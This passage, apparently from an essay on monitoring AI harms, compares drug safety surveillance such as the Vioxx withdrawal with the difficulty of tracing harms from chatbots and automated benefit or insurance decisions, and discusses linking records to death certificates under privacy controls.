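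Like AI incident databases, these systems miss many cases and receive more reports when a drug is in the news. With drugs, however, researchers can also test a suspicion in other ways, such as a randomised trial or a comparison of medical records. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Both are so common that a doctor treating one patient could not have known whether the drug was responsible.

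Medical records can answer such questions because prescriptions show who took which drug and when. AI systems seldom leave an equivalent record. A patient whose insurer stops paying for her care may never learn whether a program predicted her discharge date, and her medical records won't show it. For chatbots, the records are split between the company, which has the conversations, and the health authorities, which have the death certificates. Mengesha and colleagues recommend studying such diffuse harm through population surveys and company data instead of individual incident reports.

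Linking conversations to death certificates would give researchers access to some of the most private things people write, so it would need strict controls. A benefits agency could link its decisions to death records far more easily. It already has each claimant's name and the date of every decision, and in most countries another part of the same government registers deaths.
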